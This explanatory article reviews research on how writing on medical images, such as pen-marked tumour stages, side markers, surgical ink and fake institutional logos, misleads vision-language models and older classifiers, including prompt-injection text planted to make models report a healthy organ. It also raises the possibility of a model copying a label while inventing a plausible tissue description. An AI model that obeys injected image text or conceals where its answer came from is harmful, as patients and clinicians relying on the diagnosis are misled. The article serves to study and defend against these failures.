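# How text and markings on medical images mislead AI models

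## How writing gets onto clinical images and how models read it

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on VLMs, and so do some medical systems. Clinical images often contain writing, such as the letter that marks the side of the body on an X-ray or the measurements an ultrasound machine prints beside the picture. VLMs can read this writing, and in several experiments their answers matched the writing even when the anatomy showed something else.

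Pathologists stage a bowel tumour by how far it has grown into and through the bowel wall, from Tis (the earliest) to T4. In *A pen mark is all you need*, Clusmann, Schulz and colleagues (2024) added a handwritten-looking note with the wrong stage to pathology slides from 14 patients with colorectal cancer, then asked three VLMs for the stage. Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were right about half the time without the note but gave no correct answers with it. Sebastian Foersch, who co-led the study, says the models "almost exclusively repeated the inserted information" in *Potential weakness of popular AI models*, a notice from EKFZ for Digital Health, the Dresden research centre involved. The team queried the models in October and November 2024, and newer models have since replaced all three.

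### Who writes on images, and why

The notes in that experiment imitated ordinary practice. Pathologists write on glass slides to record the number of lymph nodes on the slide, how many contain cancer, part of the tumour stage, or a case number. They also circle tissue for molecular tests and mark some slides for teaching. To find out how common this is, Clusmann, Schulz and colleagues had five German pathology institutes each screen at least 100 randomly chosen cases from the previous five years. On average, 30.1% of cases included a slide with pen marks, and 18.1% of all slides had them. Two thirds of the marked slides carried readable text. The average was lower in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public research collection, at 11.6% of slides across nine cancer types, ranging from 0.9% (ovary) to 32.8% (prostate). Curators may have erased marks or cropped slides before uploading them, so the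 public figure is probably a poor estimate of how often slides scanned in hospitals have marks.

The best inventory of text on other kinds of image comes from work on privacy. *Report of the Medical Image De-Identification (MIDI) Task Group* (Clunie, Flanders and colleagues, 2023) lists the places where a patient's name or number can appear, and most of them are text. Besides the pen marks, pathology slides have a paper label with a code or barcode and sometimes the stain and date. The scanner photographs this label separately, but an oversized or oddly placed label can also appear in the overview picture of the slide and conceivably in the tissue image.

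When taking a radiograph, technologists place small lead letters in the beam to record left or right and the direction of the view. The image also shows objects on or in the patient's body, including jewellery with a name on it and pacemakers with a serial number. *Medical Image De-Identification Resources* (2025) reports that text added to the picture by software is rare for most types of image, but has historically been more common on radiographs and mammograms, particularly where a hospital digitised old film.

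Burned-in identification is most common in ultrasound, where Clunie and colleagues say it appears "frequently, if not always". This is because for many years hospitals captured the machine's video output instead of its digital data, so the saved images showed whatever was on the screen. That includes measurements, which the task group considers useful in some settings but a possible source of bias for the next reader in others. The group had human readers in mind, but the concern also applies to models. The position of the text also varies. In *High performance on-demand de-identification of a petabyte-scale medical imaging data lake* (2020), Stanford engineers counted 38 different image resolutions for a single GE ultrasound model, and the regions they had to blank out could differ from one resolution to the next.

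CT and MRI slices mostly have no writing on them, but the same study often includes extra images that do, such as radiation dose reports, tables of measurements, and screenshots from the workstation where someone processed the scan. In dermatology, the writing is usually on a physical object in the photo. Staff place a ruler or a paper label next to the lesion, especially in research and clinical trials. Software has trouble finding these because they can lie at any angle. Doctors also draw on the skin around a lesion they intend to remove.

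### Pixels, overlays and data fields

Whether a word reaches a model depends on where the file stores it. Most hospital images use DICOM, the standard format for medical images, which holds both pixels and descriptive data fields. A radiologist's viewer may show a side marker, an arrow and the patient's name in much the same way, though the file stores them in different places.

Text embedded in an image is part of its pixels, whether a lead letter blocked the X-rays or a machine printed the characters afterwards. Removing the text requires finding it first, often with optical character recognition (OCR), which turns the pixels of written text into characters. Painting over the text then destroys whatever was underneath.

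Under DICOM (2024), an image can have up to sixteen overlay planes, which are separate from its pixels and hold graphics or text as on-or-off dots. A person or a program, such as one that marks suspected disease, may have made the overlay. DICOM also provides for graphic annotations (text, arrows, rulers, ellipses), which the file stores as coordinates and characters and the viewer draws over the rendered image. Software can delete overlays and annotations without changing the image's pixels. In its privacy rules, DICOM (2026) notes that removing all of them may be more practical than finding and removing only those with identifying information.

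Data fields contain no picture. For example, Image Laterality takes the value R, L, U (unpaired) or B (both), and Image Comments takes free text. Viewers display many such fields at the edge of the screen. Intelerad's manual page *About Text Overlay Abbreviations* lists body part, contrast agent and exposure time among them.

These distinctions disappear in a screenshot. If a doctor captures the viewer's window and pastes it into a chatbot, every arrow, comment and name on the screen becomes pixels. The same scan can therefore reach a VLM clean or covered in text, depending only on how it was sent.

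The DICOM field Burned In Annotation records, as YES or NO, whether the pixels contain enough text to identify the patient and the date (DICOM, 2026). An image correctly marked NO can therefore still contain text, such as a handwritten diagnosis with no name. The field is also optional, and an image without it may or may not contain text.

### From pixels to an answer

MedGemma, a medical VLM from Google, is a convenient example of what happens next, because its design is public. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) gives the overall architecture, which follows Google's general-purpose model Gemma 3, and *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) spells out the image steps for Gemma 3:

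1. Software resizes the image to 896 × 896 pixels and cuts it into patches of 14 × 14 pixels. That makes a grid of 64 × 64, or 4,096 patches.
2. An image encoder of roughly 400 million parameters, SigLIP, converts every patch into a list of numbers.
3. Averaging over neighbouring patches shrinks the 64 × 64 grid to 16 × 16, which leaves 256 lists. Each corresponds to a block of 56 × 56 pixels.
4. A linear projection (multiplication by a learned matrix) brings each list to the length that the language model uses for a piece of a word, in this case 2,560 numbers. The results are image tokens.
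5. The 256 image tokens go into one sequence with the tokens of the typed question. The language model computes from the whole sequence which token is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats this until the answer is complete.

The same encoder processes pen strokes and glands as image patches, and it learns to read through training, without a separate OCR program. SigLIP is a contrastive encoder, a network trained to place images and texts in one numerical space so that matching pairs lie close together. For MedGemma, Google trained SigLIP further on more than 33 million medical image-text pairs, but gave them only 2% of the weight in the training mix to preserve what it had learned from general images.

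MedGemma 1.5 keeps this architecture and is also trained on CT and MRI volumes and whole pathology slides (*MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report*, 2026). It is less certain how far these steps apply to the commercial models used in most of the experiments. OpenAI has not disclosed the image encoder of GPT-4 or GPT-4o (*MedGemma vs GPT-4*, 2025), so applying the steps to those models is a reasonable guess.

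The trouble with commands arises at step 5. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why for text in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). A database engine handles instructions and data differently, so a programmer can enforce the boundary between them. A language model has no such boundary, because it only predicts the next token. Developers can mark certain passages as data or train a model to prioritize the user's instructions, and David C expects both measures to lower the risk without removing it.

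A VLM has some information about which tokens came from the image. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how Gemma 3 processes these tokens differently, letting each one draw on every other image token, earlier or later. But everything in the frame becomes image tokens, and nothing in the sequence separates tissue from handwriting, or a side marker the model should use from a sentence it should not obey. A blanket rule against reading text in images would also stop models from reading charts, forms and the L on a chest X-ray, which people want them to read.

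### Correlated markings, stated diagnoses and instructions

A marking can change an answer in quite different ways, and the literature tends to run them together.

Markings can mislead a model through correlation. If dermatologists mostly draw ink around lesions that worry them, ink will predict cancer in a collection of their photographs, and a model trained on that collection may learn to rely on the ink. This is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the data but is not the medical evidence the model is meant to use. The marking does not need to contain words, so a model that cannot read is equally vulnerable.

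A label that states a diagnosis, like the false tumour stage, misleads a model through its meaning, so the model has to read it. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) tested the effects of meaning and appearance separately on 600 everyday photographs with misleading words in them. Two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-8B, averaged 57% correct answers with the words in place. Changing how the words looked raised this to 65%, while changing or removing their meaning raised it to 87%, close to the 89% on the original photographs. In a further test, words relevant to the question had by far the most influence. None of these were medical images, but the finding fits the pen notes, where the written stage directly answered the researchers' question. It is also somewhat reasonable for a model to trust such a note because, as Clusmann, Schulz and colleagues concede, a handwritten label usually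 records a diagnosis that a pathologist has already made, and it is more often right than wrong.

An instruction addressed to the model works only if the model acts on the text as well as reading it. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) used text on or near images of cancers to instruct the model to report a healthy organ, something staff would have no ordinary reason to write.

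The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. A hospital logo that includes the name of an organ, for example, suggests a diagnosis without stating one. The distinctions still matter for defences. If developers made a model obey only its user, that would stop the planted instruction but not the note with the false stage, because that note contains wrong data rather than a command.

A false diagnosis written on an image can be accidental, like a note left on the wrong slide, or deliberate. For example, *OCR-Mediated Modality Dominance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested ten VLMs on 600 brain MRI studies and, in one condition, deliberately added visible text from a radiology report to the image. Prompt injection is content in a model's input that changes its output against the user's intention, often by posing as an instruction. It is called incidental injection when the content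 is text that staff or equipment put on the image for ordinary reasons. A typographic attack misleads a model by placing words in an image, with or without an instruction.

### How studies measure the effect

Most of the experiments use a paired test, which runs a model on the same image with and without a marking. Any change in the answer is then due to the marking or to randomness in the model's output, so researchers often repeat each query. In an invented example, a model first reads 100 scans without notes, of which 40 show a tumour and 60 do not. It then reads the same scans with a false note on each, which denies a tumour on the 40 scans that show one and reports a tumour on the other 60.

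| Measure | What it counts | Without notes | With false notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Tumour scans that the model calls tumour | 32 of 40 = 80% | 12 of 40 = 30% |
| Specificity | Healthy scans that the model calls healthy | 54 of 60 = 90% | 15 of 60 = 25% |
| False-positive rate | Healthy scans that the model calls tumour | 6 of 60 = 10% | 45 of 60 = 75% |
| Accuracy | All scans that the model gets right | 86 of 100 = 86% | 27 of 100 = 27% |

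Attack success rate is meant to express how often the added text moves the model to the wrong answer, but studies define it differently. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues subtract the share of lesions missed without the injected text from the share missed with it. For the 40 tumour scans above, that gives 70% − 20% = 50%. A study could also report the share of wrong answers under attack, which is 70%. A third option is the flip rate, which is the share of initially correct answers that become wrong when the marking is added. If the model still misses the eight tumours it missed without the notes, the notes flipped 20 of the other 32 answers, or 62.5%. All three figures describe the same 40 scans, so an attack success rate without its definition is close to useless for comparing studies.

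The choice of images limits what a study can measure. All 18 patients in the oncology experiment had cancer, so it could measure a miss rate but not specificity. Correct notes on images can also inflate accuracy. When the notes on the pathology slides were correct, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 100% and GPT-4o scored 84%, far above their scores on slides without notes. A hospital that tested a model on its own correctly annotated slides could get a very high score from a model that was copying the pathologist's notes.

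## X-ray labels and skin ink that misled earlier classifiers

Markings also misled image classifiers before models could read. Until a few years ago, most AI models for medical images were convolutional neural networks (CNNs) trained for a single task, such as telling melanomas from harmless moles. These CNNs take an image and return a probability for each diagnosis. They can't read the L on an X-ray, but they can learn to use the letter's shape as a shortcut.

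### Labels on limb X-rays

Besides the letter for left or right, X-rays often show the initials of the technologist who took them. In a 2021 paper in the *American Journal of Roentgenology*, Paul Yi and colleagues tested whether CNNs learn from these labels. They used MURA, a Stanford collection of 40,561 upper-limb X-rays that radiologists had classified as normal or abnormal. According to Physics World's *Deep learning for disease diagnosis confounded by image labels*, the team trained DenseNet-121 networks on three kinds of input: the original images, the same images with a black box over the labels, and the labels alone.

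They compared the networks by area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen abnormal image a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC was 0.844 on the original images and 0.857 with the labels covered. It was 0.638 on the labels alone, so the labels contained some information about which X-rays were abnormal.

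A radiologist also inspected heatmaps for 500 test images, which colour the parts of an image that contributed most to the network's answer. With the original images, 89% of the heatmaps emphasised the labels, but with the labels covered, 91% emphasised bones and other anatomy.

The heatmaps make the problem look larger than the AUC does. Covering the labels almost completely shifted the heatmaps' emphasis but raised AUC by only 0.013, a small but statistically significant gain (p = 0.02). Labels alone could not have produced an AUC of 0.844, so the network must have relied heavily on the bones even when its heatmap was brightest over the label. Because the team trained a separate network on each kind of input, the results show that networks can learn from labels, but not how often a label would change a given trained network's answer.

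The researchers "cannot determine the specific aspect of the labels" that predicted abnormality, according to Medical Xpress' *Deep learning for extremity radiographs confounded by labels* (2021). One possibility is that some technologists work mostly in emergency departments, where more X-rays show fractures, so their initials could help predict a fracture.

### Surgical ink around moles

The best evidence that a marking can change a trained network's answers comes from dermatology. Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested a CNN already approved as a medical device in Europe. The network had been trained on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images, which are magnified photographs of skin lesions.

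Researchers photographed 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas, first without ink and then with gentian violet, the dye in surgical skin markers. They then cropped the ink out of the pictures by hand. A neural network classified the lesions as melanomas or benign moles.

| Images | Melanomas it caught | Moles it called benign | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 of 23 (95.7%) | 90 of 107 (84.1%) | 0.969 |
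| With ink | 23 of 23 (100%) | 49 of 107 (45.8%) | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 23 of 23 (100%) | 104 of 107 (97.2%) | 0.993 |

The number of false alarms rose from 17 to 58 when the moles were marked with ink. Since these were the same moles, the ink is by far the likeliest cause, and the team's heatmaps also linked the false alarms to the blue markings. At least 41 (46%) of the 90 moles that the network had called benign became suspected melanomas.

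The AUC hardly reflected this, falling only from 0.969 to 0.922. Ink generally raised the network's melanoma scores, so melanomas still mostly ranked above moles, but many moles now scored above the fixed threshold at which the network reports a melanoma. Someone who compared only the two AUCs could easily conclude that ink was a minor problem.

The cropped images gave better results than the images without ink. Perhaps other things around the lesion had been raising the scores, or perhaps the network works better when the lesion fills the frame. The sensitivity figures are much less certain than the figures for moles because they depend on only 23 melanomas.

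Winkler and colleagues suggest that the network may have learned to associate ink with melanoma because ink was more common on the melanomas in its training images. They advise doctors to keep ink out of images meant for a CNN.

### How a shortcut forms in training

During training, software gives the network an image, compares the predicted probabilities with the recorded diagnosis, and slightly adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the error. It repeats this many thousands of times. The adjustments can make the network rely on a doctor's pen marks as well as on the tumour, because either can help reduce the error.

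Markings can mislead a classifier even when they are only slightly more common with one diagnosis than another. *Global Saliency* (2019) covers 12,563 photographs of skin lesions, in which ink often shows where a doctor planned a biopsy. Ink appeared with 58% of melanomas, 48% of moles and 74% of basal cell carcinomas, a common skin cancer. A network trained on equal numbers of melanomas and moles from this collection could use ink alone to raise its estimated probability of melanoma from 50% to 55% when ink is present (0.58 ÷ (0.58 + 0.48)), and lower it to 45% when ink is absent. Using this weak clue reduces the average error, so training will tend to reinforce it.

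Markings are also much easier to detect than cancer. In *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020) labelled seven kinds of artifact by hand in 2,594 images from the ISIC Archive, a large public collection of skin images. Networks trained to detect rulers and ink reached AUCs of 0.982 and 0.978. The same kind of network reached 0.863 at telling malignant from benign lesions.

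An earlier experiment shows how much information there is outside the lesion. In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019) removed the lesion from each image in stages, and trained and tested a network on the altered images at each stage. They blacked out the lesion's interior, then hid its outline behind a black box, and finally enlarged the box to cover about 70% of the picture and conceal the lesion's size. In the last stage, the network still reached an AUC of 0.711 on ISIC images, and 0.715 when trained on ISIC and tested on a separate teaching atlas. Both results are far better than guessing, which would give 0.5. A group of 157 German dermatologists had scored 0.67 on 100 complete images, but those were different images, so the scores don't show that the network beat the doctors.

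A network trained on covered lesions has to use whatever is left, so this doesn't show how much an ordinary network depends on the surroundings. But the 2020 study supports the view that the surroundings were the source of the remaining performance. When Bissoto and colleagues also replaced everything outside the lesion with the average of the training images, AUC with the large box fell from 0.711 to 0.598.

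Visible markings are probably only part of the explanation. In the hand-labelled images, each of the seven artifacts had only a modest correlation with malignancy. Many weak clues may add up, but the researchers thought it more likely that the network was using differences that people can't easily see, such as those between cameras or clinics. *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture Using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables* supports this, reporting that networks trained on 17,587 hip X-rays could identify the scanner model with an AUC of 1.00.

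### Why testing at the same hospital hides a shortcut

Developers usually train a classifier on part of an image collection and test it on the rest. Both parts come from the same staff and machines, so a shortcut that worked in training also works in the test and raises the score.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai in New York, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana. A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images together had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

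Much of the network's score of 0.931 came from telling the two hospitals apart. Ranking the images only by their hospital's pneumonia rate was enough to score 0.861. When tested on images from a single hospital, where recognising the hospital gave no advantage, the network scored just 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH.

A network trained to identify which hospital an X-ray came from was correct for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. The metal side markers were especially influential because their style and position often differed between hospitals, but removing them would still have left plenty of other clues. When the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, about 36 regions on average were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

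To check that differences in pneumonia rates caused the inflated scores, Zech and colleagues built five groups of 20,000 patients, each drawn equally from the two hospitals. In every group, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and only the share of those cases from each hospital changed.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC on Indiana images |
|---|---|---|---|
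| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network that scored highest on images from its own hospitals (0.899) scored lowest on images from Indiana. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of the images showed pneumonia, but all four unequal groups scored significantly lower there than on images from the original hospitals.

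Training and testing a network on one hospital's X-rays doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with inverted colours and had distinctive text indicating the side of the body and that a portable scanner was used. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through images by hand.

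COVID-19 classifiers were an extreme case because, early in the pandemic, developers often took positive and negative images from entirely separate sources. *Systematic investigation into generalization of COVID-19 CT deep learning models* (2021) warns that a classifier can then use any systematic difference between the sources as a sign of disease. It cites a CT model whose accuracy fell from 87.68% to 56.16% on a different dataset.

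*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) examined several classifiers for chest X-rays. The classifiers performed worse on new datasets, and the team used heatmaps and edited images to find out why. Some heatmaps highlighted the lungs, while others highlighted text, arrows or the corners of the image, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. The harm to patients was probably small. DeGrave told Imaging Technology News in *Medical AI models rely on shortcuts that could lead to misdiagnosis* that clinical use of such models was likely "rare or nonexistent", although at least one of the faulty models, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, possibly only for research.

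Testing at other hospitals catches many of these shortcuts but can miss those that come from common medical practice. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. A network that detects the tube may do well at every hospital and still miss untreated patients, the ones who need the diagnosis. Surgical ink could be a similar shortcut if dermatologists elsewhere also draw around the lesions that worry them. A paired test would reveal it even if a test at another clinic did not.

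### Attempts to remove the shortcuts

Some researchers now deal with known markings when they prepare their data. In *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images*, Polesie, Gillstedt and colleagues (2021) cropped out rulers where they could. They kept images with surgical ink because every lesion in their study was a melanoma that needed removal, so they thought ink was less likely to distinguish invasive melanomas from in situ ones. They acknowledged that doctors might in theory outline thick melanomas more often, but didn't believe they did.

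Others have tried to make the network itself ignore markings. Bissoto and colleagues tested a 2019 method that adds small networks to detect each artifact and trains the main network to make that detection harder. In their deliberately difficult test, artifacts that accompanied malignant lesions in training accompanied benign ones in the test images. An ordinary network relied on the artifacts and had an AUC of 0.447, worse than guessing. The method raised this to 0.514, about the same as guessing. On dermoscopic images from the teaching atlas, the gain was smaller, from 0.722 to 0.760. The method also requires someone to identify and label the artifacts in advance, so it offers little protection against clues that nobody has noticed.

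*Skin Deep Unlearning* (2021) used the inked and ink-free photographs from 2019 to evaluate its own approach to ink. It also added digital rulers to the ink-free photographs to test for ruler bias.

Recent skin classifiers still learn shortcuts from standard public collections, and *CAMEO* (Attia and Mukherjee, 2026) lists rulers, dark image corners and background skin tone among them. Its method estimates where the lesion is, replaces the surroundings with realistic synthetic skin, and retrains the network on the result. This cut errors caused by the background to roughly a quarter without reducing accuracy. But the method leaves the lesion unchanged, so a ruler or ink line that crosses it could remain in the training image.

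## Pen marks and watermarks on pathology slides

An ordinary classifier can learn that ink tends to accompany a disease, but a VLM can also read what a pathologist wrote. Clusmann and colleagues used false tumour stages to test whether everyday notes could mislead a model by accident. They posted a preprint with detailed percentages in December 2024, and *NEJM AI* published the study in 2025. Universitätsmedizin Mainz's press release for the journal version, *Forschende aus Mainz und Dresden beschreiben mögliche Schwachstelle populärer KI-Modelle* (2025), describes the same pattern of almost perfect accuracy when the added text was true and almost zero when it was false. Heise's news report on the journal version, *AI in medicine*, names the same three models.

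### How often slides have pen marks

Pathologists at the five German institutes found pen marks on 18.1% of slides. The lower figure for public slides comes from one team member's review of 3,795 slides. Two thirds of the marked German slides had readable text and 44.7% had marked regions of tissue, so at least one in nine marked slides had both. Multiplying the German averages suggests that roughly 12% of all slides at the institutes had readable text.

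Much of that text wouldn't give a model the answer. The examples from the public slides include case numbers and institution names, but also tumour sizes and counts of cancerous lymph nodes. The survey didn't count how often the text stated a finding or how often the finding was wrong.

A separate count suggests the German figures are not unusually high. Socolovsky, López and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient deep neural networks for cancer detection on histopathology*, checked about 1,317 slides from a study of colorectal cancer in northern Israel and found pen marks on 33%. They found none on 1,349 colorectal slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, the public collection that Clusmann and colleagues surveyed. The gap between public and hospital slides probably varies by cancer type, because Clusmann and colleagues found the most pen marks on prostate slides. *Automated quality assessment of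 large digitised histology cohorts by artificial intelligence* also links many of the unusable regions on that collection's prostate slides to ink.

The Israeli slides also show how pen marks could become a shortcut for a classifier that can't read. Pen marks appeared on 35% of slides with tumour and 26% of slides without. Because 82% of all the slides contained tumour, a pen mark would raise the probability of tumour to about 86%. Socolovsky and colleagues considered this imbalance too small to be a serious concern, and the difference narrowly missed their threshold for statistical significance. The risk is greater when the marks are concentrated in one diagnosis. In *Foundation artificial intelligence models enable high-accuracy diagnostic differentiation of hybrid neurofibroma/schwannoma*, a study of telling similar nerve tumours apart, incomplete cropping left pen marks in the training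 images of the hybrid tumours.

### True and false labels on the same slides

Clusmann and colleagues gave Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o three tasks:

- **Tumour stage:** 14 slides of colorectal cancer, with five possible stages.
- **Lymph nodes:** 13 slides from patients with breast cancer. The model had to count the lymph nodes on the slide and say how many contained cancer.
- **Mutation:** 15 slides of thyroid cancer, nine with a mutation in the BRAF gene and six with one in a RAS gene. The model had to choose between BRAF, RAS and neither. The two mutations tend to go with different tissue patterns, so the slide contains some evidence of the answer.

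The team made three versions of every slide: one without a label, one with a true label in imitation handwriting, and one with a false label. They showed each version to each model three times, which gave 42 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,134 answers.

| Task and label | Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour stage, no label | 38% | 50% | 68% |
| Lymph nodes, no label | 31% | 36% | 23% |
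| Mutation, no label | 60% | 93% | 38% |
| All three tasks, true label | 100% | 100% | 84% |
| All three tasks, false label | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the labels were false, no model gave a correct answer in any of its 126 attempts. The false labels were also far from the truth, with tumour stages always at least two steps off, such as T3 on a T1 tumour, so a model that compared the label with the tissue had a large discrepancy to detect.

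It is less clear how well the models could interpret the tissue in the first place. Claude 3 Opus scored 60% on the mutation task, the same as a model that answered BRAF every time. GPT-4o scored 38%, close to the 33% expected from guessing among three options. If a model can't interpret a slide, it loses little accuracy by copying the label, and its failure is better evidence of weak pathology skills than of a conflict between the label and the tissue.

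The best evidence of a real conflict is Claude 3.5 Sonnet's performance on the mutation task, which fell from 93% on unlabelled slides to zero on slides with false labels. The model could usually get the right answer without a label, and the false label overrode this. It probably used the tissue, but the thyroid slides are public and may have been in its training data.

Asking a model the same questions about a blank image can show whether it uses the tissue at all. *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (2026) does this with 17 models, comparing their accuracy on a blank image, a whole slide and the lesion. If a model scores as well on the blank image as on the slide, it must be relying on something other than the tissue. Clusmann and colleagues did not include a blank image in their tests.

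### Few warnings about conflicting labels

In these three tasks, the researchers asked each model to add a flag after its answer, with 1 for a problem and 0 for none, hoping it would at least warn of a mismatch. False labels led to significantly more flags than no labels in the mutation task (p = 0.015 for the three models combined), but the other two tasks showed no clear difference.

This is weaker evidence than it may seem that a model missed the conflict between the label and the tissue. The prompt was to look for inconsistencies or unusual features that don't fit a typical slide of that kind, with no mention of whether the label matched the tissue. Pen notes are common on slides, so a model could reasonably treat a slide with one as typical.

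The order of the output also matters. The models had to give a bare answer and then the flag, with no reasoning before either, so the answer was already fixed when they produced the flag. A prompt that asked them to describe the tissue, then transcribe the label, and then give a diagnosis might have produced more warnings, but the study didn't test one.

The required format also did not allow explanations. Clusmann and colleagues warn that a model could take its answer from a label and still justify it with a convincing description of the tissue. That would be harder for a doctor to catch than an answer with no explanation, but this experiment provides no evidence on how often it happens.

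### Logos of invented cancer centres

Because a model has some reason to rely on a pathologist's note, the team ran a second test with watermarks, which are logos or names added to a digital image, often to show its source. They designed logos for two fictional institutions, a national centre for ovarian cancer and one for prostate cancer. They then asked the three models to choose where the cancer on each slide came from: breast, prostate, ovary, colorectal or lung.

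The test used 15 slides of ovarian cancer and 15 of prostate cancer. Each slide appeared without a logo, with the matching centre's logo, and with the other centre's logo. Each model made three attempts at each version, for a total of 810 answers.

| Logo on the slide | Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 43% | 18% |
| Matching centre | 90% | 90% | 100% |
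| Other centre | 9% | 7% | 0% |

Without a logo, GPT-4o did no better than the 20% expected from guessing, so its accuracy could fall by only 18 points, which makes the effect look small. Comparing the two logos shows their influence much more clearly. On the same 30 slides, GPT-4o was always right with one logo and always wrong with the other. The difference was 81 points for Claude 3 Opus and 83 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The logos also made all three models much less likely to answer breast, lung or colorectal cancer, so they were shifting answers towards the two organs in the centres' names.

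The logo test shows more than the pen-label test because a logo doesn't state a diagnosis. A model that copies "T3" from a slide may be using it as a colleague's finding. To get an answer from a logo, the model has to connect the organ in an institution's name with the patient's disease, although nobody has written anything about that patient. Removing handwritten diagnoses therefore wouldn't be enough to solve the problem, because an institution's name can have a similar effect, and perhaps so can other text that implies an organ or a disease.

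The tool is meant to assess the tissue, and inferring the diagnosis from the sender's name adds nothing to what the hospital already knows. This is true even when the logo is good evidence, as when a centre treats only prostate cancer and a human might also conclude from its logo that the slide shows prostate cancer.

The test also can't separate the effect of the words from that of the drawings, because the logos both named and resembled the organs. And it doesn't show whether the models detected anything odd, because this prompt included no instruction to flag it.

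Without a logo, Claude 3 Opus recognised 58% of the prostate cancers but only 2% (1 of 45) of the ovarian ones. Nearly all of its correct answers on ovarian cancer with the matching logo were therefore due to the logo.

### An instruction to look only at the tissue

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to ignore the writing. Clusmann and colleagues repeated every query from both tests with an added instruction to focus only on the tissue and disregard labels and watermarks, which could be misleading. This doubled the number of answers from 1,944 to 3,888.

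The instruction made almost no difference to accuracy with false labels and logos. Across all four tasks, accuracy went from 4.2% to 4.7% for Claude 3 Opus and stayed at 0% for GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 2.8% to 6.5%, or about eight more correct answers out of 216, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.06).

If the models had obeyed the instruction when the labels and logos were true, their accuracy would have dropped to about what it was on unmarked slides, which for GPT-4o was roughly 33% across the four tasks. Instead, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 91% to 100% (p = 0.0002). Mentioning labels in the prompt may have made GPT-4o rely on them more, but the experiment wasn't designed to test this. Accuracy changed little for the two Claude models, from 96% to 98% for Claude 3 Opus and from 96% to 93% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

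The preprint concludes that prompt engineering is insufficient, which is a broad claim to base on one added instruction that the team didn't try to refine. A prompt had helped in their earlier experiments with deliberately planted instructions, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better after a reminder to prioritise ethical standards. They suggest that a planted command to deny an obvious tumour may alert a model, while a label with a plausible stage looks like normal data. The result does show that a hospital can't assume a sensible-sounding instruction works without testing it.

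### Few patients, small images and old models

The 3,888 answers come from only 72 slides. Asking a model about the same slide three times shows how consistent it is but doesn't add patients, so the accuracy figures for unlabelled slides are imprecise. In the tumour stage task, each slide changes a model's accuracy by seven percentage points, so the ranking of the three models could easily change with a different set of 14 patients.

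The effect of false labels is much more certain because it was so large. If a model's true accuracy with such labels were 7%, its chance of getting all 42 slides wrong would be 0.93⁴², or about 5%, assuming the slides are independent. An accuracy much above 7% would therefore be hard to reconcile with the result, even with this small sample.

The models also saw much less detail than a pathologist would. A whole slide typically has around a billion pixels and takes up about 1.5 GB, according to Socolovsky and colleagues. The VLMs received images of 3 to 5 MB, partly because some accepted at most 5 MB per image. When the tissue is less detailed, a clear label is relatively more useful, so the study may overstate how much a model that can zoom in would rely on labels.

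Low resolution is probably not the whole explanation, though. The team chose tasks that pathologists can do fairly easily without high magnification. Socolovsky and colleagues' own network, trained to detect colorectal cancer, reached an AUC of 0.99 on images with one-sixteenth of the original resolution in each direction. Detecting cancer is easier than staging it, but their result shows that a heavily reduced slide can still contain plenty of diagnostic information.

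All three were general-purpose models that are now about two years old, and none had approval for diagnosis. EKFZ for Digital Health expects models trained specifically on pathology to be less prone to these errors, but the study didn't include any. Training on pathology slides could also make these errors more likely if many of the slides have correct notes, because copying the notes would then reduce the training error.

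Repeating the experiment on newer systems should be feasible. Some pathology VLMs now read whole slides by splitting them into thousands of tiles, and *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* considers it impractical to edit such slides faithfully for a paired test. That is a serious problem for changing the tissue itself, but adding a pen mark beside it should be much easier. Pathologists could even photograph real slides before and after writing on them, as the dermatologists did with surgical ink.

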